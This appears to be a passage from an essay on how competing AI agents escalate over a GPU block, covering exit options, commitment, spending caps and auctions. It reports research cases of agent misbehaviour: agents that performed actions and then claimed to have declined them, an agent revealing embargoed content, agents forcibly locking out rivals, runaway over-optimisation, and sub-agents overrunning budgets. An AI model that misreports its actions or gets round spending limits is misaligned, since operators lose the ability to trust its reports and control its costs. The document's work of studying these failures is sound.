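If an agent has no action for withdrawing, or if that action has no effect, the agent is forced to persist. An agent also can't use an exit it doesn't know about, but the operator can fix that with a sentence in the instructions. An agent that faces a penalty for leaving can still choose to leave, but the penalty makes leaving less attractive than it would be in the contest alone.

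### The price of a missing exit

Suppose the GPU contest runs from 8 p.m. to midnight and charges each agent one credit a minute for as long as it stays in. If neither agent can leave, each pays 240 credits to compete for a block worth 100. The winner ends up 140 credits behind and the loser 240.

If both agents can leave and use the random waiting times from the war of attrition, each is prepared to wait 100 minutes on average. The first leaves after about 50 minutes on average, when each has spent 50 credits. Only about one such contest in 120 would last four hours (probability e^(−4.8), or 0.8 per cent). An operator whose agents regularly compete until midnight should check whether they can leave before looking for a fault in their judgment.

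A penalty for leaving makes agents fight for longer. If an agent that leaves must pay f credits on top of its fees, outlasting the rival gains it V + f, meaning the prize plus the penalty it avoids. By the same reasoning as in the ordinary war of attrition, each agent then pays average fees of

(V + f)/2,

and the one that leaves pays f as well. With a penalty of 50 credits, the fees rise from 50 to 75 each, and the two companies lose 200 credits between them instead of 100. Half of the increase is the penalty itself, and the other half comes from the longer fight.

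### An exit that does nothing

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes an attempt to withdraw that had no effect. Language models ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived, concluded that the business was failing, and sent a formal notice of closure. The simulation kept charging the fee, and the model then tried to contact the FBI.

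A run could end only when the model had used up its 2,000 messages or had failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. If the model wrote something without using a tool, an automatic message reminded it to keep going. These rules were part of the simulation, so they would have been an obstacle even for a model with an excellent reason to close the business, or for a newer and better model. In this case, a good manager would have kept the business open because the goods were on their way.

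### Going on when leaving is possible

An agent may ignore a working exit because its operator told it never to give up or because training rewarded it for finishing. Anthropic observes that agents keep working until they reach their objective or hit a roadblock. To check whether the instructions are the cause, one can change them and nothing else. If the agent then leaves, the exit was already usable. Past spending is a less likely cause. In the tests where Bose found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, his samples were large enough to rule out one larger than about 2.3 percentage points.

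Incentives can also keep an agent in a contest it is free to leave. In the live auction run by Ferraz and Houf, the player who was behind could concede at any time, and the round also ended if they did nothing for ten seconds. A player who left lost only their bid, yet one pair in seven still bid more than the prize on average. As in the dollar auction, at every step one more raise can look better than leaving.

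That trap explains raises by the player who is behind. The player in front had no need to raise, because its costs rose only if it bid again. Yet raises made while already ahead accounted for 54 per cent of what the typical participant added to the price. In an exploratory analysis, people made more of these raises when Ferraz and Houf told them the opponent was or might be human, and fewer when told it might be an optimising machine. Perhaps the players were trying to look determined so that the other side would give up, but the experiment did not test this.

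### Giving up the exit on purpose

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and deterrence, saw an advantage in being unable to retreat. In Payne's summary, Schelling argued that material strength alone does not make a threat credible, and that a party also has to communicate its resolve and limit its own future options. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly disables the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

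In the GPU contest, company A could show company B an irrevocable order to pay one credit a minute until B leaves or midnight comes. B would have to spend 240 credits even to be still in the contest at midnight, for a block worth 100, so it leaves at once and A gets the block for almost nothing. But B can issue the same kind of order. If both do, and a coin toss at midnight decides the winner, each company loses 190 credits on average. The expected gains, with A's first, are:

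| | B keeps its exit | B removes its exit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its exit | 0, 0 | 0, 100 |
| A removes its exit | 100, 0 | −190, −190 |

When both agents have exits, their payoffs are zero because winnings and fees cancel out on average in the random war of attrition. Each company wants to remove its agent's exit if the other keeps one, and to keep it if the other has removed one, so the choice is a game of chicken. If each removes its exit with probability p, removing it earns an average of 100(1 − p) − 190p credits, which equals the zero from keeping it when p is about 34 per cent. At that rate, neither agent can leave on about one night in eight, and together they spend 480 credits on each of those nights. Average spending across all nights is still 100 credits, the full value of the block, but the losses are concentrated in fewer, worse nights.

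A commitment also fails if the rival doesn't know about it. If B is unaware of A's order and waits a random time as usual, each agent pays about 91 credits on average. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet doomsday machine deters nobody because its builders have not yet announced it.

An extra option to withdraw cannot make an agent without a rival worse off, because the agent can ignore it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models such an agent, which asks a human for missing information, keeps searching for it, and can withdraw the question if the search succeeds. Schelling's argument depends on a rival that reacts to the option itself, even if nobody ever uses it.

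Once A's order is running, A's agent cannot leave, so its persistence is forced. Whoever issued the order chose this while leaving was still possible. The order is evidence of the agent's willingness to fight if the agent issued it, but it is evidence only about the operator if the operator disabled the exit to frighten rivals.

### Restarts, lockouts, penalties and successors

Operators often use a supervising program that restarts software whenever it stops. If this program restarts an agent a minute after the agent leaves the contest, the fees continue and the agent has not really withdrawn. An agent that doesn't remember quitting might quit repeatedly, mistaking each attempt for a free choice.

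A rival can end an agent's participation by locking it out, as in Anthropic's codebase experiment. The agent is no longer persisting, but it has not withdrawn either, because the rival removed it. An observer who counts lockouts as peaceful exits will overestimate how readily agents give way. A lockout can also cause forced persistence. If agent A has a standing order that pays one credit a minute, and agent B locks A out of the account that controls the order, A can no longer cancel it.

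Suppose an agent lost points in training whenever it used its quit tool, but is no longer penalized for using it. By the four conditions it can withdraw, and only a trained habit holds it back. Whether an option the agent has learned never to take is still a real option depends on how strong the habit is. If a clear instruction gets the agent to leave, the exit is usable. If no instruction works, the tool is useless in practice, and the operator needs to train the agent further or stop it from outside. The agent's persistence during the original training was poor evidence that it preferred to stay, because quitting was penalized.

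The last hard case is an operator that replaces an agent that withdraws. When an agent leaves after paying 40 credits, its company's system may automatically enter a copy. The company then keeps paying and the rival faces the same opponent, so the withdrawal has no effect. If a manager instead considers the 40 credits already paid and decides to enter a new agent, the company is persisting by choice. In both cases, giving the agent a better way to exit would not end the contest, because the operator decides whether to continue.

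### What continuing shows about an agent

If an agent had no way to leave a conflict, the fact that it kept fighting doesn't show that it was willing to fight or that it is aggressive. Many set-ups give agents no way to leave, so escalation in them may reflect the set-up rather than the agent.

Bayes' rule makes the starting premise more precise. Let q be the chance that an unwilling agent would leave. If a willing agent always stays, an unwilling one stays with probability 1 − q, so seeing an agent stay multiplies the odds that it is willing by

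1/(1 − q).

Without an exit, q is zero and the odds do not change. Staying multiplies the odds by 10 if unwilling agents would leave nine times in ten, but by only about 1.1 if they would leave one time in ten, perhaps because the exit is hard to find or carries a penalty.

An agent that cannot leave a contest may still reveal something by how hard it competes. In the race for compute that Huang and colleagues ran, every agent had to request at least 2 teraflops, so none could drop out. But an agent that requested 8 had chosen to go above the minimum.

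There is some support for the claim that many experiments lack an exit, though nobody seems to have counted them. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes an explicit quit action as a departure from many standard designs, in which an agent can choose only among actions that serve its task. In Huh and Mohapatra's war of attrition, a formatting error could keep a player in the game.

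Escalation may reflect the set-up, but some agents escalated when they could have left. Payne's models never made a concession, though they could have surrendered. In Anthropic's codebase conflict, agents could stand aside or agree to a truce, yet many episodes ended by force. Both cases show that being able to leave is not enough to end escalation. However, Payne's scoring penalized concessions, which gave the models a reason to continue.

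A better test would run the same contest with and without a working exit and change nothing else. There seems to be no published test of this kind with language-model agents. The closest experiments gave agents an exit from a task or a conversation, but the agents had no rival.

### Telling agents that they can quit

Bonagiri and colleagues gave 12 models 144 tasks in a simulated environment, with tools for actions such as transferring money, controlling door locks and handling medical records. In each task, the user's request was harmless but left out something important. The researchers used three prompts. The first did not mention quitting, the second added that the agent could quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Qwen3-32B, which was also one of the 12 models, scored each run for safety and helpfulness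 on scales from 0 to 3.

The table gives results for four of the models. The changes in score compare the "must quit" prompt with the one that did not mention quitting.

| Model | Quit when told it could | Quit when told it must | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.0% | 72.2% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 57.6% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 11.8% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
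| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 2.1% | +0.12 | +0.15 |

Across all 12 models, telling agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 points, and telling them when they must quit raised it by 0.40. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 under the stricter prompt. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act", which telling them they can quit does not overcome.

The agents quit by giving a final answer that explained why they would not go on. They could probably have done this under the original prompt too. If so, the offer made them aware of an option they already had. That awareness made a large difference for Claude 4 Sonnet. Llama 3.3 70B never used the option, although it had the lowest safety score of all the models under the original prompt. This is consistent with a compulsion to act or a failure to notice danger.

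GPT-5 quit only one task in 144 when told that it could, but this is weaker evidence of a compulsion to continue, because it may have found safe ways to do so. Its safety score was already 1.78 when the prompt didn't mention quitting, which is higher than any other model scored when simply told it could quit. The higher quit rates under the stricter prompt are also hard to interpret as free choices, since the agents were following an order to quit.

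The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because it includes models that hardly ever quit. The six proprietary models, which quit more often, lost about 0.10 points on average. That is still a modest loss, and the prompt is easy to try. But we can't tell from the study how readily an agent would leave a contest, where quitting lets a competitor win.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested 17 newer models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should act. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records, meant that it should refuse or ask a question. The models acted correctly in 80.6 per cent of the tasks that called for action, but held back correctly in only 59.1 per cent of the others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5 per cent of pairs.

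The agents often had the information they needed. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had returned that reason. GPT-5.4, for example, read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. Nothing prevented it from stopping, so an inability to withdraw cannot explain the failure.

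In 115 runs, agents carried out the action and then claimed to have declined it. An agent's report that it has stopped is therefore poor evidence that it has. To confirm a withdrawal from the GPU contest, an operator would have to check that the fees have stopped.

### Models that leave conversations

A chatbot normally cannot leave a conversation. Even if a user abuses it at length and it writes that it wants to leave, it has to reply. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, studied what models do when they can leave. They tested three ways for a model to leave: calling a tool, writing a string of text, and answering an inserted question about whether it wanted to leave.

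Ensign and colleagues had three open models continue real conversations from two public collections. The models left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of them, depending on the model and the form of the exit. The researchers think these rates are overestimates. A different model had written the earlier replies in each conversation, which may have inflated the rate by up to four times, and they estimate a 22 per cent rate of false exits in response to the inserted question. After correcting for both, they estimate real rates of 0.06 to 7 per cent.

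The form of the exit also changed which conversations the models left, and the order of the two options in the inserted question could strongly affect the answer. An agent that ignores one kind of exit might use another, so designers should not assume an agent is content to stay just because it never uses the quit tool.

Leaving is different from refusing. In up to 13 per cent of the real conversations, a model left without refusing the user's request. A model can also refuse a request and stay to answer the next one. In a contest that charges by the minute, an agent that refuses to raise its fee but stays in has not withdrawn, because it is still paying.

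Ensign and colleagues also built BailBench, a set of 1,630 prompts on which some models leave the conversation. The median rate of leaving was 1.7 per cent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 per cent for Anthropic's and 3.9 per cent for open models. Of the prompts, 1,460 are requests for something harmful, so the results may not apply to a contest that is harmless apart from the resources it uses.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses BailBench as a welfare test, running every prompt ten times for each version of a model. It adds 59 innocuous prompts as a control, on which a well-behaved model should never leave. The test always lists the option to leave first, and order can affect the answers, so comparing two versions is more informative than the leaving rate of either version by itself.

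Some products already let a model withdraw. By July 2025, Claude Opus 4 had a tool that closed a conversation and blocked further messages. Its instructions allowed this only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user and an explicit warning, and never in a mental health crisis. Auren, a personal growth app built on Claude, lets the model block a user from all chats, temporarily or permanently. A wider block matters if the user could otherwise resume the same dispute in a new conversation.

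### Do operators need agents that persist?

An agent that gives up at the first difficulty is of little use. Anthropic notes that more capable models can work longer partly because they resolve more obstacles themselves. It also describes a tension between letting agents work unsupervised and wanting them to stop when something is unclear. Some exits are clearly premature. For example, Ensign and colleagues found that a Qwen model sometimes chose to leave after a user correctly pointed out a mistake.

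But an operator can give an agent a working exit and still tell it to persist. For example, the company could let its GPU agent leave but instruct it to stay until it has spent 60 credits.

The results from *AgentAbstain* suggest that training an agent to persist can, but need not, make it worse at stopping. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly in 90.5 per cent of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly in 65.4 per cent of those that did not. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.5 per cent on acting and 79.0 per cent on holding back. The two models got both tasks right in almost the same share of pairs. Across all models and types of task, acting and holding back had a weak negative correlation of −0.25.

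A company may also have a reason to fight past the value of tonight's block. If losing 140 credits tonight persuades the rival to yield on the next two nights, the company gains 200 credits later and comes out 60 ahead. This is a commitment in Schelling's sense, and the company should make it deliberately, because an agent that cannot stop will keep fighting even when no later contest is coming.

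An operator that does not trust its agent's judgment can put a separate check between the agent and its tools. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) tests this approach in 144 simulated scenarios in personnel management and computer operations, comparing agents with no policy on abstaining, agents with a written policy, and agents behind an enforced checkpoint. The checkpoint checks for missing information, confirms the state of the system with at most five retries, and uses another model to check whether anyone has authorised the action. Such a check could block the GPU agent's next raise, but if the contest charges by the minute, the fees would continue until something withdrew the agent from the contest.

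### Can a rival bully an agent out?

If company B learns that A's agent withdraws at the first display of determination, B can display determination every night and take every block. Schelling's argument seems to imply that A would do better if its agent couldn't withdraw.

An agent that can leave does not have to leave whenever its rival wants it to. In the random war of attrition, both agents can leave at any minute, yet each still gets the block half the time because neither can predict when the other will leave. An agent that always leaves at once gives up its share of the blocks but pays no fees. An agent that fights only breaks even on average, so a company whose agent always leaves ends up no poorer than if its agent had fought.

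The damage is greater if the company needs the block, for instance to meet a deadline. But then the block is worth more than 100 credits to the company, so its agent should be willing to stay longer, which it can do without giving up its ability to withdraw.

An agent that cannot withdraw is harder to intimidate, but a spiteful rival willing to lose 240 credits can keep it paying until midnight. An agent that can leave may stop paying after the first few minutes.

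## Stopping rules, budgets and caps

An agent that is free to leave a contest still needs to know when to go. The usual advice in economics is to look only at the next unit of spending, and to continue while

p · V > c,

where c is the cost of that unit, p is the increase in the chance of winning that it buys, and V is the value of the prize. What the agent has already spent does not appear in the rule, so an agent that follows it cannot commit the sunk-cost fallacy. In the Tullock contest, this rule alone stops the spending, because each extra credit buys a smaller increase in the chance of winning.

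### Why the next step is not enough

In the dollar auction, the rule favours a raise whenever the trailing agent thinks its rival has more than a one in ten chance of stopping. If it puts the chance at one in five, a raise costing 10 credits has an expected gain of 20 − 10 = 10 credits, however much the agent has already paid.

How much an agent gains by learning from its rival's behaviour depends on what it believed at the start. The agent that began with no opinion gave up after nine answered raises. Suppose earlier auctions have given agent A an estimate equivalent to five stops in ten raises. After B has answered n more raises, A's estimate of the chance that B will stop is 5/(10 + n), which falls below one in ten only after 41 answers. By then the agents have spent 405 and 410 credits, a total of 815 for a block worth 100, even though A followed the rule correctly at every step.

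An operator can prevent this by fixing a total in advance, and the price of doing so is modest. Take an agent that has paid 5 credits, is behind, and believes that B will stop one time in five. It expects to make five more raises with a gain of 10 credits each, so continuing without a limit is worth 50 credits to it. A ceiling of 95 credits allows only nine more raises, which are worth

50 · (1 − 0.8⁹) ≈ 43 credits.

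The ceiling therefore costs the agent about 7 credits if the agent is right about B, and limits its loss to 95 credits if it is wrong and B never stops.

At the ceiling of 95 credits, the rule for the next step still favours another raise, so an agent that can lift its own ceiling seems to have a good reason to do so. The operator should therefore keep control of the ceiling. It should also keep the ceiling secret, because a rival that knows it is 95 credits will stay in and bid 100.

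Some models may also be slow to leave for reasons unrelated to this calculation. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested people and models on a task where they chose which nets to fill and could drop one for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, never more than once in a run, and filled fewer nets than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as persistent as people and chose its next net almost perfectly. The task had no rival, and newer models have since replaced both, but a difference this large is a reason to test how readily an agent switches before relying on it.

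### Goals that an agent can satisfy

Another way to limit an agent's resource use is to give it a goal that it can finish. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to describe aiming for an aspiration level, meaning a result that is good enough. If an agent is told to get six hours of GPU time by Friday, rather than as much as possible, it has no reason to compete for more once it has six.

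Setting a level beyond which an agent has no use for more of a resource works well when there is enough for every agent to reach its level. In the race for compute that Huang and colleagues ran, every agent had a reason to ask for the maximum. If each of the five agents had needed 4 teraflops and had no use for more, they could have shared the server's 20 without a slowdown.

A satisficing goal works less well when only one agent can reach its level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) models an agent that tries unfamiliar actions until one meets its level and then settles on it. If no available action meets the level, the agent keeps searching. This happens when two agents each need the whole GPU block, because at least one must miss its level however much they spend. The goal then needs a second part, such as accepting half a block or tomorrow's block once the price passes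 60 credits. The model also covers adjusting the level based on experience, which is one way to provide this second part.

Language models do not always respect such a level even when they understand it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to keep a quantity near a target. The quantity changed randomly each round, falling by 1 unit on average, and the model chose how many units to add. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added. In any round when the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of distance. Adding one unit when the quantity was already 10 above the target therefore earned 1 point but lost 110 points each round until the quantity came down.

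Both models mostly managed a single quantity, but with two independent quantities they often drove one far above its target and sometimes neglected the other. One model began adding more in each round than in the last, even though its instructions for the next round showed the points it was losing. The failures typically came after tens of rounds of sensible play, when the model's memory was still far from full. Models that failed this way usually did not recover, according to Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*.

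Another test had two totals, each with diminishing returns, so the best plan was to keep them balanced. The models often increased one and ignored the other. An explicit hint about balance improved their play considerably but did not remove the problem.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to a runaway optimiser, a system that pushes one measure upwards at the expense of everything else. They suggest that the models may be copying their own recent actions instead of responding to the results. That would matter in a contest because an agent's record there consists largely of its own raises. But the researchers tested only two small models, which developers have long since replaced, in ten runs of 100 rounds per model, and identified the patterns by reading the logs. The results show that the failure can happen but give little idea of how often it does.

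Other evidence suggests that restraint varies by model. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes groups of agents, each group running on a single model, that shared a stock of fish for up to 12 months. Groups that took more than 70 per cent of the fish at the first harvest typically ran out within two months. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took less than half and lasted the full year, whereas GPT-4o-mini and all the Llama and Qwen models tested ran out. This setup is closer to a contest than the BioBlue tests are, because the agents had to restrain themselves while others drew on the same stock.

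In a slot-machine experiment by Lee and colleagues, which Pihlakas and colleagues cite, models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own targets and bet sizes. An operator that gives its agent a satiable goal should therefore still decide how much the agent may spend to reach it.

### O'Neill's solution for equal budgets

A budget can change how two agents compete long before either runs out of money. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, analyzed the case where both bidders have the same finite budget. In his example, two players with $2.50 each bid for a dollar in steps of 5 cents, and the first player should open with 60 cents and the second should not bid.

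Waniek and colleagues give the general formula. If the budget is b steps and the prize is worth s steps, the first bid is

((b − 1) mod (s − 1)) + 1,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. A dollar is 20 steps of 5 cents and $2.50 is 50 steps. Dividing 49 by 19 leaves 11, so the first bid is 12 steps, or 60 cents, as in O'Neill's example. With the 5-credit steps of the GPU contest, two agents with 250 credits each are in exactly the same position, and the first should open with 60 credits.

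Working backwards from the budget shows why. Nobody can outbid an agent at 50 steps. An agent at 31 will jump to 50 if challenged, because it would spend 19 more steps to win a prize worth 20. A rival below 31 would have to spend at least 20 to reach 50 first, and any smaller challenge would only provoke the jump, so the rival does better to quit. By the same argument, an agent at 12 can safely threaten to move to 31. There is no lower safe position, because 12 − 19 is negative.

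O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction is not a trap in itself and that real escalation depends on some irrationality in the bidders. But the solution assumes that both bidders know the budgets and the value of the prize, that they cannot collude or make threats, and that each trusts the other to reason the same way. It also assumes that a bidder stays out whenever bidding and not bidding are equally good.

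The answer is very sensitive to the budget. Two agents with 285 credits each have 57 steps, and the first should open with 19 steps, or 95 credits. With 290 credits each, the opening bid falls to a single step of 5 credits. Suppose A has 290 credits and B has 285, and each wrongly assumes throughout that the other's budget equals its own:

| Move | A's fee | B's fee |
|---|---|---|
| A opens | 5 | 0 |
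| B answers | 5 | 95 |
| A answers | 100 | 95 |
| B answers | 100 | 190 |
| A answers | 195 | 190 |
| B answers | 195 | 285 |
| A answers | 290 | 285 |

Each time the agent responds, it spends 95 credits and reaches a position where, by its own calculation, the other should quit. B stops only when it runs out of money. By then the two have spent 575 credits on a block worth 100, because a 5-credit error about the budget went unnoticed.

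Wolfgang Leininger's 1989 reply did not depend on any such mistake. Waniek and colleagues report that he showed the game also has equilibria in which bidders act at random and do escalate. O'Neill's rule about staying out excludes these equilibria, because an agent chooses at random between raising and stopping only when the two are equally good, and in that case the rule requires it to stop. O'Neill's result is therefore best read as one possible outcome between well-informed bidders with equal budgets, and it does not show that escalation must be irrational.

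Lescanne and Perrinel's objection to finite versions of the game is sound for Shubik's original, which sets no budgets. It is weaker for software agents, because their operators can give them accounts with a hard limit. O'Neill's other assumptions are harder for operators to meet, since rival companies rarely publish their budgets and may increase them.

### A cap on the war of attrition

The organiser of a contest can also cap each party's spending. Suppose the cluster runs the war of attrition as before, but ends it once each agent has paid m credits, then tosses a coin to decide who gets the block.

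Near the cap, neither agent wants to leave. An agent that has paid x, and is sure that its rival will stay to the end, can pay the remaining m − x credits for half a chance of the block. This is worthwhile if

m − x < V/2,

so for a block worth 100 credits, nobody leaves during the last 50 credits before the cap. Earlier than that, the agents leave at the same random rate as in the game without a cap. The two phases fit together because, exactly 50 credits before the cap, staying to the end is worth nothing on average, and neither is leaving.

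With a cap of 100 credits, then, the agents may leave at random until each has paid 50, and after that both stay. The chance that both reach 50 is e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. Each agent's average payment is the area under the curve for the first phase plus 50 more credits on the nights that reach the second:

∫₀⁵⁰ e^(−x/50) dx + 50 · e^(−1) = 50 · (1 − e^(−1)) + 50 · e^(−1) = 50.

Average total spending is therefore still 100 credits, the full value of the block. The cap stops the pair from spending more than 200 credits in a night, but the pair now spends exactly 200 on 37 per cent of nights, whereas without the cap it spent 200 or more on only about 13.5 per cent. The cap is useful to an operator that wants to avoid rare, very large totals, but it does not reduce average spending.

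A cap of 30 credits is low enough for the second phase to begin at once. Both agents pay 30 and a coin toss decides the winner, so total spending is 60 credits and each agent expects to gain 20. When two agents each value the block at 100 credits, average total spending is twice the cap if the cap is below 50 credits, and 100 credits if it is above 50. The sealed contest that Liu and colleagues analysed has the same threshold when budgets are equal.

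If the contest charges 10 credits a minute, the cap of 30 credits is a time limit of three minutes. With a shorter limit, the companies spend less, but at a few seconds the outcome is nearly random. The randomness is harmless here because the block is worth the same to both companies.

### When a cap raises total spending

Caps can backfire when the prize is worth much more to one side. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, studied two lobbyists who each make one sealed payment to a politician, who rewards the larger payment and keeps both. If the prize is worth v₁ to the stronger lobbyist and v₂ to the weaker one, average total spending without a cap is

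v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁).

Suppose the GPU block is worth 100 credits to company A and 20 to company B. The formula gives spending of 20 · 120/200 = 12 credits. Spending is low because B knows that A can outbid it, so B pays nothing four times out of five, and A can bid modestly too.

If the cluster forbids payments above 9 credits, A can no longer outbid B when B pays 9. Paying 9 gives B at least an even chance of a block worth 20, so the payment is worthwhile. Both companies therefore pay 9 every time.

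| | No cap | Cap of 9 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Average total spending | 12 | 18 |
| A's chance of getting the block | 90% | 50% |
| A's average gain | 80 | 41 |
| B's average gain | 0 | 1 |

The cap raises spending by half and far more often gives the block to the company with less use for it. The two companies' combined gain falls from 80 credits to 42. Of the 38 credits lost, 6 come from the higher spending and 32 from the worse allocation.

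With these values, a cap between 10 and 20 credits leaves average spending unchanged, a cap between 6 and 10 raises it, and only a cap below 6 lowers it. With more companies, even a lower cap can raise spending. If a third company values the block at 18 credits, it stays out when there is no cap, and the average total is still 12. A cap of 5 credits would reduce the total to 10 with two companies, but with three, all of them pay and the total rises to 15.

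Che and Gale add that a cap could have the same effect in a war of attrition where the stronger side would otherwise drive the weaker one out at the start. The equal-value calculation above doesn't cover this case, because neither GPU agent in it is strong enough to drive the other out.

Caps generally work better than this example suggests, because an organiser seldom knows the companies' values when it sets one. Matějka, Onderstal and de Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, conclude that a lower cap can raise total spending for particular values, but always lowers the total expected before the values are known. Suppose the block is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20 credits to each company, independently of its worth to the other. Without a cap, total spending averages 100 when both values are high, 20 when both are low and 12 when they differ, for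 an overall average of 36 credits. With a cap of 9, the total is 18 in every case. The cap raises spending when the values differ, but saves much more when both are high. It still gives the block to the company that values it less on half of the nights when the values differ, so an organiser has to weigh that loss against the savings.

### Enforcing a budget on an agent

All these results assume that limits hold, and in practice many do not. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases between 2023 and 2026 in which agents overran their budgets, across 21 frameworks for building agents. A typical cause is a loop that retries a failed request at a few cents a time, which can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Another 47 entries mostly record frameworks that lacked a spending limit or users who asked for one. The cases come from public reports of problems, so they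 show that overruns recur in unrelated software but not how common they are.

Operators can put the limit in several places. A small program alongside the agent can add up the cost of its calls and raise an error once the total passes a threshold, although the agent has already paid for the call that crossed it. A proxy, a server that passes on the agent's requests, can keep the total instead. A payment company can give the agent a wallet and refuse requests when the wallet is empty. Model suppliers let operators limit the length of each reply, but this doesn't limit the number of replies. Time limits need a supervising program with its own clock, because an agent stuck in a loop may never check the time.

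To prevent an overrun, the software must estimate each call's cost, reserve that amount, and refuse the call if the budget can't cover it. Safe estimates tie up extra money. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the average cost of a call, so an operator spending $500 a day might need to set aside $3,000. Counting tokens (the units of text by which suppliers charge) more exactly brings the reservation close to the true cost, but adds about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Khan found no overrun in 160 live tests of his system. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter did equally well with the same estimates.

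Reasoning models are a large exception to Khan's guarantee. They generate hidden text before they answer, and suppliers charge for that text even though the limit on reply length does not cover it. For these models, Khan recommends relying first on the suppliers' own settings for how much a model may reason.

A token budget also doesn't limit what an agent pays in a contest. The GPU agent might use a fraction of a credit's worth of tokens to order a fee of 500 credits, so the operator needs a separate limit on the account that pays the fees. If the agent has a standing order to pay one credit a minute and runs out of tokens before the account reaches its limit, it can no longer cancel the order, and the payments continue. An operator can avoid this by making the order expire when the tokens run out, or by reserving enough tokens for the agent to withdraw.

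### How agents get round a limit

A limit on one agent may fail as soon as the agent delegates. Suppose an agent with 100 credits left starts three sub-agents at once. Each checks the shared balance, sees 100 credits and spends 60, so together they spend 180. Khan traces 11 cases in his catalogue to this kind of race. When he reproduced it, the sub-agents exceeded the limit in all 30 trials. A counter that let only one sub-agent at a time read and change the balance prevented the overrun in all 30.

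Khan's own remedy is to divide the budget, so that each sub-agent receives a share and the parent's budget shrinks by the same amount. He implemented this in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that tries to copy a budget or spend it after giving it away. This protects against programmers' mistakes within a program, but it cannot prevent an operator from starting a second agent with a fresh budget.

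Copies of this kind matter most for caps on a contest. In the sealed contest with a cap of 9 credits, the block is worth 100 to both companies, and a random draw decides among the accounts that tie for the highest payment. With one account each, the companies spend 18 credits in total, and each expects to gain 41. If A opens a second account, it pays 18 credits for a two-thirds chance of winning and expects to gain about 49. B then has the same reason to add accounts. They reach an equilibrium at three accounts each, which triples total spending to 54 credits. A fourth account would cost a company 9 credits but raise its chance of winning by only 7 percentage points, which is worth 7 credits.

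A lower cap would not help much, because the companies would open more accounts. The accounts would then work like lottery tickets, and total spending would approach the 50 credits of the Tullock contest. That is half of what two equal companies would spend on average without a cap, so even a cap that companies can evade reduces spending. To get the full benefit, the cluster would need a way to identify which accounts belong to the same operator.

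Caps can also draw in new competitors. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* reports that American states that limited contributions from political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money, ended up with more of them. Very strict limits had the opposite effect. The paper argues that a moderate cap gives lobbies more bargaining power with politicians, which makes forming one more worthwhile. This differs from one donor splitting into several, but an organiser that tracks only spending per account would miss the increase in either case.

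Agents may also move their spending somewhere the cap does not reach. In Kaplan and Wettstein's comment, also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, bidders can exceed the cap if they accept extra costs, such as the risk of punishment. If the full cost of a given bid is the same for both sides and rises smoothly with the bid, the higher bid always has the higher cost. The bidders can then treat the contest as if they were bidding costs directly, which makes it equivalent to the original game without a cap. In the example with values of 100 and 20, the companies would together bear an average cost of 12 credits whatever the cap. Che and Gale (2006), in a reply under the same title, distinguish their own rigid cap from one whose effect on cost is continuous.

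Pastine and Pastine describe the same result for political donors who have a less efficient way to contribute once they reach the cap. If the politician has no preference between the two sides, the cap changes neither who wins nor the donors' total cost, but the politician receives less of value.

A cluster can make its own cap on fees rigid by rejecting any payment above 9 credits, which is far easier than policing donations. But the agents could then flood the cluster with requests or send its staff long arguments for an exception. If these also affect who gets the block, the cap has only shifted the competition from fees to requests and appeals, and the cluster needs to limit those too.

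## Changing how the prize is priced and awarded

A cap limits how much an agent can spend but does not remove its reason to outspend its rival. The cluster can remove that reason by changing what an extra credit buys or what the loser forfeits.

### A sealed auction in which losers pay nothing

In a sealed second-price auction, each agent sends the cluster one secret bid. The higher bidder gets the block and pays the other agent's bid, and the loser pays nothing. If the block is worth 100 credits to an agent, it can do no better than bid 100. A higher bid changes the result only if the rival has bid more than 100, and the agent then pays more than the block is worth. A lower bid changes the result only if the rival's bid is between that lower bid and 100, and the agent then misses a block it could have won at a profit.

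If the block is worth 100 credits to A and 50 to B, A wins the auction every night and pays 50. In the war of attrition with the same values, B won two nights out of three. If the block is worth 100 to both, the winner of the auction pays 100 and neither company gains anything. The war of attrition has the same result on average, so the auction does not make the block cheaper, but it ensures that neither company ends the night with a loss.

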